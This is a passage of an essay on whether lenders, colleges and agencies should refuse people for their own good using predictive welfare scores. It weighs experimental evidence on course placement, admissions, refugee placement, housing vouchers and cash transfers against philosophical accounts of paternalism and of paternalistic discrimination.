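Many colleges now put students they consider unprepared straight into the college-level course and require a support class alongside it. This is a milder restriction, because students get the course they may have wanted but must spend more time and often more money on it. Cullinan, Novak and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revealing Readiness* what they believe is the first experiment to compare this arrangement with the college-level course alone. Eight colleges took part, and four produced usable results after one semester. Students whom a lottery placed in the college-level course without the required support class were just as likely to complete it as those who had to take both, and they earned more credits overall.

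Some advisers in the trial used the old placement materials by mistake or changed placements they disagreed with, and at two colleges siblings compared their recommendations and wondered why they differed. Many students in the comparison group also ended up in traditional remedial courses, particularly in maths, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the support class. A related trial in Texas, reported in *Placement Matters* (Cullinan, Novak and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that students gained a little from a less restrictive rule. They earned 0.4 more credits in a semester, but there was no discernible effect on whether they completed college-level English.

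A protective rule sounds most reasonable for the least prepared students, but the lotteries cover them worst. *New Kentucky research complicates the corequisite course consensus in higher education* (Xu and Backes, 2026) gives more direct evidence about them. It reports that support classes had modest benefits in English and in one kind of maths but have not proven effective for college algebra. Where the least prepared students also had to take a remedial course first, fewer of them enrolled in college-level courses. This doesn't prove harm by itself, since some of the students who didn't enroll might have failed, but it fits the New York finding that people who have to wait for a course often never take it.

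### Would weaker applicants do better at a less selective university?

Selective universities face a similar argument. The "mismatch hypothesis" holds that a student admitted with much weaker grades than her classmates will struggle, and that she would learn more and be more likely to graduate at a less selective university. If that were true, a university could honestly tell her that it was rejecting her for her own good. The argument comes up most often in disputes about affirmative action, under which American universities gave some preference to applicants from under-represented ethnic minorities.

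The California ballot measure Proposition 209 provided a test by banning the use of race in admissions at the state's public universities from 1998. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) linked records of everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to the colleges they attended and their later wages. It then compared the change in minority applicants' outcomes after the ban with the change in other applicants' outcomes over the same years, a method known as difference-in-differences.

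After the ban, minority applicants ended up at less selective universities, broadly as mismatch theorists recommend. Fewer of them earned a degree, and fewer earned one in science or engineering. The less qualified applicants, who should have gained according to the theory, lost the most. Average wages in the applicants' twenties and thirties also fell, mainly among Hispanic applicants. The ban also discouraged thousands of qualified minority students from applying at all.

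Another analysis of the same ban gives the theory some support. *Affirmative action and university fit* reports that the graduation rate of minority students at the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after Proposition 209. It presents evidence that some campuses are better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones. It attributes 18 percent of the rise, or about 0.8 of a percentage point, to students being better matched to campuses.

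A university can raise the graduation rate among students who enrol just by admitting fewer people who are likely to drop out. Mount St. Mary's could have raised its retention rate in a similar way, by getting struggling students to leave. Applicants as a group may still be worse off, because some of those turned away would have graduated. Bleemer's data include the rejected applicants, so his results are better evidence of how refusal affected them than the graduation rate among enrolled students.

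The Californian evidence is more relevant than much of the research on targeting because these applicants asked for places and were refused. But the ban changed the odds for whole groups, and no model predicted how each applicant would fare. A university that could predict applicants' welfare very accurately might still find individuals who would be better off elsewhere. It could not defend turning away minority applicants with weaker grades by claiming that such applicants generally benefit, because in California they appear to have ended up worse off.

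### Sending refugees where they are likeliest to find work

Governments that resettle refugees often decide where they will live. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed an algorithm for making these decisions, using records from a large American resettlement agency and from Switzerland. The algorithm predicts from earlier refugees' experience how likely each new arrival is to find work in each available place. It then assigns people to maximize total predicted employment without exceeding any place's capacity.

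The researchers estimated that placing people by prediction would have raised the share of refugees in the United States in work soon after arrival from about 34 to 48 percent, and the share of asylum seekers in Switzerland in work in their third year from about 15 to 26 percent. These are large gains for a change that costs very little, but they are simulated. The researchers reassigned people on paper after they had already arrived, and used the model to predict how they would have done.

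Simulations of this kind tend to overstate the method's benefits, because an algorithm that picks the place with the best estimate will sometimes pick one that the model has overrated by chance. The researchers tried to guard against this by testing the predictions on refugees whose data had not been used to train the model. Results could still differ in real assignment, for instance if many people with the same skills arrived in the same town. Switzerland began a trial in 2018 in which officials follow the algorithm for some asylum seekers and the usual procedure for others. The estimates above predate that trial.

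In both the United States and Switzerland, the study compares the algorithm with the way officials already assigned people, and the refugees in question had little say under either system. In the United States, refugees with relatives in the country usually joined them, and the main estimates concern people without such ties. Swiss authorities chose each asylum seeker's canton. So the study can't show whether the algorithm would choose better than the refugees themselves, who may know about a cousin's restaurant or a town where people speak their language.

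The method also doesn't send everyone to the place that is best for them. Suppose two refugees are to go to Bern and Geneva, and each city has room for one.

| | Chance of a job in Geneva | Chance of a job in Bern |
|---|---|---|
| First refugee | 50% | 20% |
| Second refugee | 45% | 35% |

The algorithm sends the first refugee to Geneva and the second to Bern, for a total of 0.85 expected jobs, compared with 0.65 the other way round. The second refugee would have had a better chance of finding work in Geneva. An official could truthfully tell her that the decision puts more refugees into work, but not that it was best for her.

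### Vouchers that worked only in better neighbourhoods

The clearest experiment on restricting how people use a benefit is the American government's Moving to Opportunity programme, though it didn't use prediction. Between 1994 and 1998, it assigned 4,604 poor families in five large cities, most of them living in public housing, to three groups by lottery. One group got a voucher towards private rent that they could use only in neighbourhoods where less than 10 percent of people were poor. A second group got an ordinary voucher they could use anywhere, and the third got no voucher.

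The restriction discouraged or prevented many families from moving. About 48 percent of those with restricted vouchers used them to move, compared with about 66 percent of those with ordinary ones, even though the first group also had help from housing counsellors. So roughly 18 in every 100 families would have moved with an ordinary voucher but stayed put because the programme offered them only a restricted one.

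For years the results looked disappointing because the parents who moved didn't earn more. Then in 2016 Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz looked at tax records for the children. Those who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery, and who moved with a restricted voucher, earned about $3,500 (31 percent) more a year in their mid-twenties than they would have otherwise. Those who were already teenagers did not gain and may have lost, perhaps because moving disrupted their lives and they had little time left to benefit.

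Comparing the restricted voucher with the ordinary one tests whether the officials' restriction helped children more than their parents' own choices did. Among all young children whose families were offered a voucher, including those who never moved, the restricted voucher raised annual earnings by an average of about $1,600 and the ordinary voucher by about $1,100. The difference favours the restriction but is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore have come from the voucher itself, and families who chose their own neighbourhoods may have done nearly as well for their children.

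The experiment is also an awkward precedent for protective refusals. It restricted parents' choices, but the case for steering them to richer areas rests mainly on the benefit to their children, although moving also improved some adults' health and made many of them happier. A state has more licence to restrict a parent for her young child's sake than for her own. Everyone in the restricted group also faced the same rule, and nobody used a family's records to predict that it would do badly in the neighbourhood it wanted.

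### Cash for the poorest, or for those who would gain most

Charities and governments usually direct cash to the poorest people they can find. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) asked whether cash helps those people most. They used an experiment in rural Kenya in which a charity gave households unconditional cash, with the timing varied at random. From data on 4,749 eligible households, they predicted how much each would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, and found that the two groups overlapped.

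Without the cash, consumption per person was 45 percent lower in the poorest half than in the half with the most to gain, but the cash raised consumption by 64 percent more in the half with the most to gain. Roughly speaking, a charity choosing between the two should favour the poorest half only if it values an extra shilling there at more than 1.64 times an extra shilling in the other half. Many people would, and the researchers allowed for that by giving more weight to gains for poorer households. Even with fairly strong weights, their calculations selected at least as many of the households with the most to gain as of the poorest. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), concludes that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive here unless the charity's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

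The result depends on the outcome measured and the statistical method. On an index of food security, the poorest households seemed to gain more, though the researchers think this is partly because the index reflects food per person and the households that gained most were large. Models simpler than the causal forest badly overestimated the effects, so the households they picked gained much less.

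Haushofer and colleagues point out that maximising an outcome such as consumption over several years can serve two different purposes. It may be what the households themselves want, in which case they differ only in how good their opportunities are. Or it may reflect a paternalistic official's preference, such as for people to save and invest rather than spend at once. The model might give a low score to a household that would spend the money on a funeral, even if that household would get exactly what it wanted.

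Under either rule, a household would miss out because the money was limited, not because anyone thought cash would hurt it. The same is true of a study of reminders, in which a student refused one would lose almost nothing. Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess reported in 2025 on an experiment with more than 53,000 American college students, which tested messages encouraging them to renew their applications for financial aid. In one year, sending messages to everyone raised the share who renewed early by 6.4 percentage points, from 37 percent.

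Athey, Keleher and Spiess found that text messages did most for students with a middling chance of renewing. If a college could message only half its students, concentrating on this group would have achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of messaging everyone. Choosing students at random would have achieved 50 percent, and choosing those least likely to renew would have achieved even less. Perhaps many of the students least likely to renew had already decided to leave, or had problems that a text message couldn't fix.

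Austria's employment service made a similar guess when it planned to favour job seekers with middling prospects, but in most of the trials that Sharma and Wilder examined, people with worse prospects gained more. An agency has to measure who gains most from each kind of help it offers, because a ranking that works for text messages may be useless for courses or cash.

### When students choose for themselves

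Hardly any of these studies compares prediction with what people would choose for themselves. The two partial exceptions both come from American colleges. In the first, a community college accidentally let students decide whether to take remedial maths, and Kosiewicz and Ngo (2019), in *Giving Community College Students Choice*, compared them with students placed by a test. More students chose the higher-level courses, and on average choice led to better outcomes.

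But the benefits went mostly to white, Asian and male students. Women and Black and Hispanic students placed themselves in the lowest levels of maths more often than the test would have. Kosiewicz and Ngo suggest that stereotypes about who is good at maths may have affected these students' choices. If so, some students chose easier courses than they could have managed, and showing them a good prediction might have helped. That would be a reason to offer them a harder course, but not to keep anyone out of one.

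The second case is a large public university in the Midwest where students answer a questionnaire about their experience of writing. The university advises those who score 16 or below to take a developmental writing course first, and the rest to go straight into the standard one. Students can ignore the advice. Godfrey (2025), in *How Does Course Recommendation Impact Student Outcomes?*, studied about 21,700 of these students and found that 30 percent of those advised to take the developmental course didn't.

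He compared students who scored just above and just below the cutoff, and found no significant difference in their grades or pass rates in first-year writing. Earlier studies that used the same method where placement was compulsory had mostly found that developmental courses set students back. One explanation is that letting students opt out removes the harm, because those who don't need the course can skip it. But unlike community college students, students at this university had an average high-school grade above 3.8 out of 4, and over 90 percent graduate, so there wasn't much room for anyone to do badly. The comparison also measures the effect of receiving the advice, so it doesn't show whether the 30 percent who ignored it were right to.

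Three of the eight colleges in Cullinan and colleagues' trial let students place themselves with some guidance. All three kept self-placement and changed only the guidance, so their results can't show how self-placement compares with assignment.

Prediction has done better than some crude rules, such as a single test or a preference for the poorest, and simulations suggest it could do better than officials at placing refugees. But in almost every setting covered here, no one has tested whether it does better than the applicant's own choice. The nearest thing to a test was in New York, where students were worse off when a fairly accurate model kept them out of a course they could otherwise have taken.

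A college could test the question directly by asking students which course they want before running the lottery. Suppose 1,000 students apply and the model would place 800 of them in the course they want. Those 800 would take the same course either way, so their results couldn't show whether the students' choices or the model's placements work better. Of the other 200, perhaps 120 want the college-level course but would be placed in the remedial one, and 80 want the reverse. The college would give a random half of each group their choice and place the rest by prediction. Only the group of 120 would provide evidence about protective refusals, and that is so few students that many colleges would have to take part to distinguish a real effect from chance.

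## What is wrong with refusing a competent adult for their own good?

Suppose a college ran that experiment, and the students whom the model placed did better than those who chose for themselves. The college would then know that it could help some people by overruling them, but it would still have to explain why it should make the decision. A well-informed outsider could improve on many of the choices adults make, such as whom to marry or when to change jobs, but few people think a good forecast entitles the outsider to decide. Most philosophers who write about paternalism towards competent adults think it is wrong in one respect, although a large enough benefit can sometimes justify it. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, calls this the mainstream view. Philosophers disagree much more about what makes paternalism wrong, and some of their answers imply that a lender does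 nothing wrong by merely refusing to lend its own money.

### Withholding what the applicant had no right to

A lender could say that it doesn't interfere with anyone by refusing to lend its own money. Dworkin gives the example of a father who leaves one child's inheritance to a sibling. The father could say the same, and Dworkin is inclined to agree with him.

A case in *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) suggests otherwise. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she keeps going without earplugs. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys to protect her hearing. Many people would call this paternalistic, even though the car is his. In a variation in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022), Rob hides the keys because he doesn't want Fatima to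 use up his petrol, and the charge of paternalism no longer applies. Rob withholds the same thing in both cases, so his reason must make the difference.

Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, published in 2000 and quoted by Groll, covers Rob's case. On her view, a person acts paternalistically towards another when she substitutes her own judgement or agency for the other's because she thinks her judgement is in some way better. The matter must concern the other's interests or be properly the other's to control. Not acting can also be paternalistic, and Shiffrin adds that someone can be paternalistic while acting entirely within her own rights.

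When a woman asks to borrow money for her rent, the lender is entitled to decide whether to risk its money, and she is entitled to decide whether a month of debt at 18 percent is worth it to her. A lender that expects a loss can refuse her without judging whether the debt is worth it to her, but one that refuses her for her own good substitutes its judgment on that question for hers.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, sees no important moral difference between steering someone by acting and steering her by withholding something. Either way, the paternalist compares what she would do under each of his options and chooses the one whose outcome he prefers for her. A welfare score formalizes that comparison.

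How much the refusal takes from the applicant depends on who is refusing. In the simplest case, a statute grants a payment to everyone who meets certain conditions, and an official who withholds it from a qualifying claimant for her own good deprives her of something she is entitled to. This is like the version of Groll's story in which Rob hides the keys to Fatima's own car. A place on a training course that officials may grant or refuse at their discretion is more like a loan.

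A town's only lender owes the woman nothing, but if it refuses her she cannot borrow at all, just as Fatima could not get to the concert without Rob's car. If the town has ten lenders, a refusal from one may do no more than waste an afternoon and slightly lower her credit score. But all ten will refuse her if they buy the same welfare score, or if the law requires them to refuse people like her, as the EU's directive does for borrowers who are unlikely to repay. Most of the refused applicants in the FCA's survey did not borrow from anyone else, though some may have decided that they could manage without the money.

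On Shiffrin's definition, every one of these refusals is paternalistic if the lender or official has the same motive.

### Lost liberty

The most familiar complaint about paternalism is that it stops people doing what they want. John Stuart Mill held that a person's independence is absolute in conduct that concerns only herself. The complaint explains well why withholding a guaranteed benefit is worse than refusing a loan to someone who can apply to many other lenders.

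Groll thinks that Joel Feinberg, who developed Mill's view in the 1980s, would probably say that Rob does nothing wrong, because he does not limit Fatima's liberty. By the same reasoning, a lender with plenty of competitors could refuse people for their own good without doing wrong. But Fatima might well resent Rob's reason even if she had a taxi waiting outside, and Mill's view can't explain that resentment, because she would have lost no liberty.

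The appeal to liberty faces two further difficulties. First, very little of what anyone does concerns only herself. The woman who needs rent money already owes her sister, so her sister has a stake in whether she borrows. Second, Groll suspects that talk of liberty depends on a more basic idea. We can call a refusal an interference only if we already think the decision was properly hers to make, and the fact that it was hers then seems to explain the wrong.

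### Distrust of her judgement

Shiffrin, Cholbi and Jonathan Quong argue that paternalism is wrong because it disrespects a person's ability to run her own life, as Groll did in earlier work. The paternalist treats an equal as someone whose judgement he may set aside. In an example of Groll's that van Oosterum discusses, a patient doesn't want an operation, and her doctor treats her wishes as one factor in deciding what would be good for her. The patient can fairly complain that her refusal should have settled the matter. A lender would make a similar mistake if its model treated "wants the loan" as one more feature that raised the applicant's welfare score by a couple of points. Her request doesn't oblige the lender to lend in the way that a patient's refusal obliges a doctor not to operate, but it can settle whether the loan is worth having from her point of view.

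Cholbi's version also explains why some kinds of paternalism are worse than others. He divides rational agency into three powers, which he illustrates with a woman trying to keep a friend from drinking. Recognition is seeing something as an option worth considering, and she would override it if she removed alcohol from the options her friend thinks about. Discrimination is weighing an option's merits, and she would distort it by exaggerating the dangers of drink. Satisfaction is carrying out a decision. If her friend had already resolved not to drink, she might interfere with this power by lying to him about an invitation to a bar so that he kept to his decision. Cholbi thinks overriding recognition is the most serious, because it shows the deepest mistrust, and interfering with satisfaction is the least.

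A lender could hide the loan from people with low welfare scores, so that they never consider it, or frighten them with exaggerated warnings. If it refuses a woman who has weighed the loan and chosen it, it replaces her judgment with its own. Cholbi regards this as more serious than helping her do what she has already decided to do. Showing her an honest forecast and arguing with her would usually not be paternalistic, because both work through her own reasoning.

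The obvious objection is that distrust may be accurate. People reason badly about money, and a lender may have records that prove it. Begon points out in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that everyone's judgement fails at times, so noticing when it does need not be insulting. David Enoch, another philosopher whose view van Oosterum examines, also sees nothing wrong with merely believing, correctly, that someone is about to harm himself. In his example, a friend asks to borrow money, and you are sure that he will use it in a way that leaves him worse off. Enoch thinks the wrong comes from acting on that belief when the friend asks what his spending has to do with you.

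Cholbi answers that respect for someone's judgement would be worth little if it lapsed whenever she judged badly. He borrows Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect: once a person has a minimum of competence, others should not treat her differently because of how competent they think she is, much as a judge sets aside hearsay even when it is probably true. On this view, a lender should be uneasy about the personality questions that Bryan and colleagues used in Egypt, which asked business owners whether they tended to act first and worry later. A lender that used the answers to limit someone's borrowing would be judging how competent that person is beyond the minimum, which Carter thinks it should not do.

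An ordinary welfare score is harder to classify, because it predicts how a loan will turn out and doesn't assess the borrower's reasoning. The lender can say that it doesn't think she is foolish, and that it has seen how the same loan worked out for 1,600 other people. That answer is reasonable until the lender tells her the forecast. If she still wants the loan, the lender can refuse for her sake only by trusting its own judgment over hers. She may have a good reason to disagree, such as an eviction her landlord has already started.

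### A right to control one's own good

Groll now argues that hard paternalism violates competent adults' right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Other people may still help, provided they care whether the help is welcome. Rob didn't care, so he wronged Fatima even though he hid nothing of hers.

Sheintul objects that, on this view, Amy would owe her colleague Sam something like an apology for buying him a book as a birthday present, purely to please him, which is absurd. Groll would say that Sam has implicitly authorised the gift. Sheintul replies that Sam has not waived any right, and that colleagues don't usually have the kind of relationship in which one could take a waiver for granted. Sheintul suggests that we instead have a right against other people taking over decisions that are properly our own. If Sam had asked for no books and Amy gave him one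 anyway to improve him, she would be overriding his decision. Decisions about health, education and property plausibly count as one's own in this sense, so decisions about taking a loan to pay the rent or a place on a course usually would too.

The applicant has a complaint under either right, since she asked for a loan, not protection. A student's position is less clear. Groll thinks a professor may require drafts for the students' own good, because students give professors some authority to shape a course with their good in mind. A college could argue that the same authority lets it require a remedial class. A lender would find that harder to argue, at least when it is selling loans rather than giving paid advice.

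Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), argued in *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)* (2024) that people have a power over their own good similar to a car owner's power to decide whether others may drive her car. Once someone rejects a benefit, he argued, others may no longer use it to justify what they do to her. He has since published the argument as a paper. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises it by comparing unwanted help to a trespass on something that is ours to control.

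So a lender that turns the woman down must leave her welfare out of its justification. It still has a reason to refuse if it expects to lose money on her, but not if the loan would be profitable and nobody else would suffer. Lacking a reason matters a great deal for a public agency, which must be able to justify its refusals, and less for a private lender, which normally doesn't have to justify keeping its money. Parry could answer that the lender wrongs her by using her good against her will, whether or not it needed a justification.

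Van Oosterum, responding to earlier versions of Parry's argument, finds the comparison with property mysterious. A reason can be about the applicant because it concerns how her life will go, but that doesn't make it hers to withdraw. His main objection is that the view is too strong. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson in which Tom, a competent young man bitterly disappointed over something like a lost job, decides to kill himself, knowing that he would probably change his mind later. Tom's friends have tried and failed to talk him out of it. If his good can't count as a justification once he has rejected it, nobody could justify stopping him for his own sake, and van Oosterum thinks that is plainly wrong.

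Van Oosterum makes a related criticism of Enoch and of Groll's earlier work. They allow that a person's welfare is a genuine reason but hold that others should not act on it. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this kind of block an exclusionary reason. In his example, a banker has to decide on an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the deal, however good it looks, but it doesn't count for or against the deal itself. If respect for autonomy excludes welfare in this way, even an enormous benefit can't count, and nobody may stop Tom. If an enormous benefit *can* count, autonomy is only a strong reason to be weighed against welfare, and there is no need to talk about exclusion. Van Oosterum argues that drawing a line at death doesn't help much, because it is hard to see why excruciating pain should fall on the other side of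 it.

His own proposal is to weigh autonomy against welfare. If overruling an informed adult is as bad as a loss of 20 points of well-being, the predicted loss of 7 points is far too small to justify refusing the woman, while preventing Tom's death would easily justify overruling him. But nobody knows how to measure that badness, and a lender that wanted to refuse more people could choose 5 points instead of 20.

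The dispute between Parry and van Oosterum may not matter much for small loans, because they disagree about what to do when someone's life is at stake. Van Oosterum himself says one might feel more compelled to respect a friend's autonomy when he is only asking for money.

### The case for overruling people

Sarah Conly thinks philosophers value autonomy too highly. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people reason so badly, in ways psychologists have documented, that their free choices often defeat their own goals. She would ban cigarettes, require people to save more and limit how much debt they can run up. If a man mistook antifreeze for a sports drink, nobody would respect his choice and let him drink it. Conly sees many ordinary mistakes as similar, and she doubts that information is enough to prevent them. When she was writing, about 20 percent of adults in the United States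 still smoked, although the dangers were well known.

She judges an intervention by whether it does more good than harm, including the psychological and social harm caused by the interference. She thinks people who, out of respect for autonomy, let others ruin themselves show less respect for human beings than they think.

Conly's argument supports something rather different from a lender's welfare score. She wants laws made by an elected government, and rejects individuals interfering in each other's lives. She also argues from weaknesses that everybody shares, and says they give no group a claim to power over another. And she has grave, obvious harms in mind, whereas a predicted loss of 7 points with a margin of error of 8 is neither grave nor obvious.

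*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) gives another reason to prefer laws, which is that general legislation doesn't depend on detailed information about each person and so is less likely to stigmatise anyone. A motorcyclist who has to wear a helmet knows that every other motorcyclist does too, whereas a woman with a low welfare score learns that the lender thinks people like her shouldn't have what her neighbour can have. The essay warns, however, that lawmakers can also look down on the people they protect.

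But general rules treat different borrowers alike. A ban on loans at 18 percent a month would protect the woman but also stop the courier from repairing his motorbike. If a welfare score could reliably tell them apart, refusing loans on the basis of that score would overrule fewer people and do more good than a ban. So a private lender's best reply to Conly is that its model is more precise than her laws. That reply depends on the model's accuracy, and the experiments described so far give little reason to trust predictions about people whom a lender would otherwise have approved.

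Dworkin makes the same point about consequentialism, the view that one should judge actions or rules by their results. He argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a consequentialist should sometimes accept paternalism if there is a way to tell when it helps from when it does harm. If there isn't, and paternalism usually does more harm than good, a rule against it is better than deciding case by case. Telling these cases apart can be hard, as it was at the New York colleges, where acting on accurate predictions left some students worse off.

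Autonomy can also be an argument for paternalism, because a short restriction now can leave someone freer later. Dworkin's example is stopping people from taking drugs that would destroy their minds, and Mill argued similarly against letting people sell themselves into slavery. Debt can reduce a person's options too, and the damage to British payday borrowers' credit records may well have limited their later choices.

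A month's loan restricts freedom far less than slavery does, though, and a refusal can also close off options. If the landlord evicts the woman, she may lose her job and her children's school along with the flat. A lender that relied on this argument would need to predict how much freedom she would have with and without the loan, which a score for income or mood doesn't measure. It would also have to lift the restriction at some point, whereas a model that refuses her until her recorded features change could restrict her indefinitely.

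### What a score leaves out

Philosophers often illustrate soft and hard paternalism with Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him to find out whether he knows about the damage. A soft paternalist thinks the passer-by must then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks the passer-by may sometimes be right to stop him anyway.

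Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only when someone has chosen bad means to her own ends, as when a driver who cares more about safety than convenience doesn't wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist may also interfere because he thinks her ends are mistaken. In lending, the four kinds might look like this.

| Kind of paternalism | Example of a refusal | What the lender would need to find out |
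|---|---|---|
| Soft | She thinks 18 percent is the yearly rate | Whether she understands the loan |
| Hard | She understands the loan and accepts the risk | Whether the harm is bad enough to overrule her |
| Weak | She wants to be out of debt by spring, and the loan makes that unlikely | What she is trying to achieve |
| Strong | She would rather pay for a big wedding than have savings | Whether her priorities are mistaken |

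The two distinctions overlap, since someone can fully understand a loan and still choose it when it is a poor means to her own ends. Cholbi argues that hard and strong paternalism are usually worse than soft and weak paternalism because they show more distrust of the person's ability to decide what is worth doing.

A welfare score doesn't show whether a refusal is soft, because it doesn't measure whether this applicant understands the terms. If only a third of 300 applicants with the woman's features knew the interest rate, as in Malawi, a lender that refused them all would overrule about 100 people who knew what they were asking for. Even if a better model showed that 90 percent of such applicants misread the rate, asking her would still be the quickest way to learn whether she is one of them.

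The lender might say that the applicant can't be informed because she doesn't know her own score. That is true if the lender keeps it from her, but the soft paternalist's remedy is to tell her. The lender can then no longer cite her ignorance of the score as a reason to refuse. Conly would object that people can hear a fact without grasping it, since they often "sort of know" the risks they run. Conly uses this to argue that nobody can draw a clear line between soft and hard paternalism. But there are still clear cases of each, and refusing the applicant in the hypothetical case, a competent adult who has read the terms, is close to a clear case of hard paternalism.

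The score doesn't show that a refusal is weak paternalism either. To show that the loan would defeat the applicant's ends, the lender has to know what they are. The courier wants to keep his job, so a lender could try to predict whether he will still have it in two years. If it instead refuses him because people like him are gloomier after borrowing, it has decided that his mood matters more than his job. That is strong paternalism even if nobody at the company has an opinion about how couriers should live, because somebody chose the outcome that the model predicts, and that choice applies to every applicant.

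Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, draws a related distinction between paternalists who think someone's judgement is mistaken by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, and those who think it is mistaken by a standard from outside her point of view. A lender that has only averages of other people's outcomes has learned nothing about whether a customer would agree with it on reflection, though it might like to say that she would. The Nigerian researchers did ask people, and hardly any said they regretted borrowing.

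A lender that refuses an applicant because of her score, without knowing more about her, must be prepared to defend hard paternalism, and often strong paternalism too.

### Must a lender take part in harm?

A lender may instead refuse because it does not want to make money by hurting people. Groll says that what Rob does may not be straightforwardly paternalistic if he cares mainly, or just as much, about not helping Fatima damage her hearing. He credits Shiffrin with exploring this point in depth in an essay that defends courts' practice of refusing to enforce seriously unfair contracts. A judge can refuse to help a landlord collect on such a lease without thinking the tenant is foolish.

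This reason concerns the lender's own conduct. The lender can respect the woman's decision to borrow and still decline to lend to her. We don't generally think people must help with a plan they believe is harmful just because a competent adult chose it, and a private lender has the same freedom to refuse.

If a lender refuses an applicant only because it doesn't want to take part in harming her, it has no reason to object if she gets the money elsewhere. But if it warns other lenders about her, or supports a rule that would make them refuse her too, it is trying to control what happens to her.

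The excuse is also less convincing from a company that sets the terms. Rob didn't write the concert programme, whereas the lender chose to charge 18 percent a month and demand the whole sum after four weeks. If those terms make the loan harmful, the lender can avoid taking part in the harm by offering better ones, at least if it could do so without losing money. Refusing her while selling the same loan to people with higher scores makes sense only if the harm comes from her circumstances.

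Complicity also requires some confidence that there will be harm. If a loan would hurt 60 of 100 applicants and help the other 40, the lender can't claim that lending to those 40 would have made it complicit in harm.

An official has less room than a lender to refuse someone for their own good. If the law guarantees a person a benefit, the agency must pay it even if the official believes the money will do harm. A lender with a legal duty to refuse may have no view about the customer and simply be obeying the law. Dworkin calls a law like this impure paternalism, because it restricts people besides those it protects. The EU's directive restricts lenders for the sake of borrowers, just as a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers.

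### When the protection falls on one group

Protective refusals may also fall more heavily on some groups. The best evidence comes from hiring. In *Paternalistic Discrimination*, Buchmann, Meyer and Sullivan (2024) recruited 495 people with hiring experience in Dhaka, Bangladesh, for an experiment about a one-night office job. Each employer made ten choices between a man and a woman, and the researchers carried out one of them. All the workers would get free, safe transport home after the shift, but the researchers told only some of the employers. The employers who didn't know about the transport hired 21 percent fewer women than those who did.

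An employer might prefer men for other reasons, so Buchmann and colleagues designed the experiment to hold those constant. They told employers that the women and men had applied without knowing about the transport and wouldn't learn of it until after the shift, so it couldn't affect who applied or how well they worked. That left concern about women travelling home at night as the reason for employers to respond to the transport. The employers who scored highest on a survey of protective attitudes responded almost four times as strongly as the others did.

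In another part of the experiment, some employers learned that a woman would get a surprise payment of 1,000 taka ($10) if they hired her. That was at least twice the price of a taxi home. Workers preferred the cash to the transport, but employers hired significantly fewer women when the women would get cash rather than transport. It seems the employers didn't trust the women to spend the money on a safe journey.

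The employers also overestimated the danger. When the researchers ran a similar test on 770 potential applicants, leaving out the information about transport reduced the number of women willing to work by only 15 percent. The women wanted about 200 taka more to do the job without transport, while employers behaved as if it was worth 1,400 taka. Buchmann and colleagues note that the employers' caution may protect women if employers know the risks better, but deprives women of good jobs if the women know them better. They found no such caution among female employers, but there were too few of them to be sure.

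No software was involved, but a welfare score could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. If a loan appears to hurt women more than men, a model that includes sex will refuse more women. Removing sex from the data may not help if occupation or spending habits predict it. The evidence can also be too weak to establish such a difference. The two accounts of the South African lottery disagree about whether approval was worse for women's mental health or men's, so a lender could have cited either one to justify refusing a different sex for its own protection.

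The objection would remain even if the prediction were accurate. Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, argue that protecting one group against its will is disrespectful even when it benefits the people in it, because it denies them a power over their own lives that others keep. If a man and a woman both want a risky loan and the lender lets only the man decide for himself, it treats her as having less authority over her own good than he has over his. That is a further wrong, in addition to whatever is wrong with paternalism towards anyone. They don't think this further wrong always makes the policy wrong overall.

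They describe a dilemma that arises when groups face different risks. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a loan. Debt collectors threaten women more often, so the loan would seriously harm 300 of the women and 100 of the men, and the lender knows which ones.

| Policy | Women overruled | Men overruled | Women harmed | Men harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone the loan would harm | 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
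| Refuse 100 women and 100 men it would harm | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Lend to everyone | 0 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

The lender can protect both groups completely, but only by overruling three times as many women as men. If it lends to everyone, it respects their choices equally, but three times as many women as men are harmed. Refusing equal numbers of women and men makes the refusals look fair but leaves 200 women unprotected. Midtgaard and Pedersen think there are weighty reasons against restricting women's lives further because society has made them riskier, even when the restrictions would work. In this example, the lender could avoid the dilemma by controlling its debt collectors, much as the transport in Dhaka dealt with the journey home.

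Midtgaard and Pedersen argue that paternalistic discrimination can sometimes also disrespect the people it leaves out. A lender that protected only men from a harmful loan could be showing that it cared less about what happened to women.

Some differences in how groups are treated may be easier to defend. Pedersen, in *For the Greater Individual and Social Good*, argues for more paternalism towards the young than towards the old. Young people have lived fewer years, so they have probably had less well-being so far, which gives their interests some priority. Everyone is young once, so a rule based on age can also treat people equally over a whole lifetime, which a rule based on sex cannot. But one of Pedersen's arguments counts against paternalism towards poorer people, who tend to have shorter lives ahead of them. Poorer people also most often need expensive loans and public benefits, so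 they would be the most likely to be refused for their own good.

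## Can consent make such a refusal acceptable?

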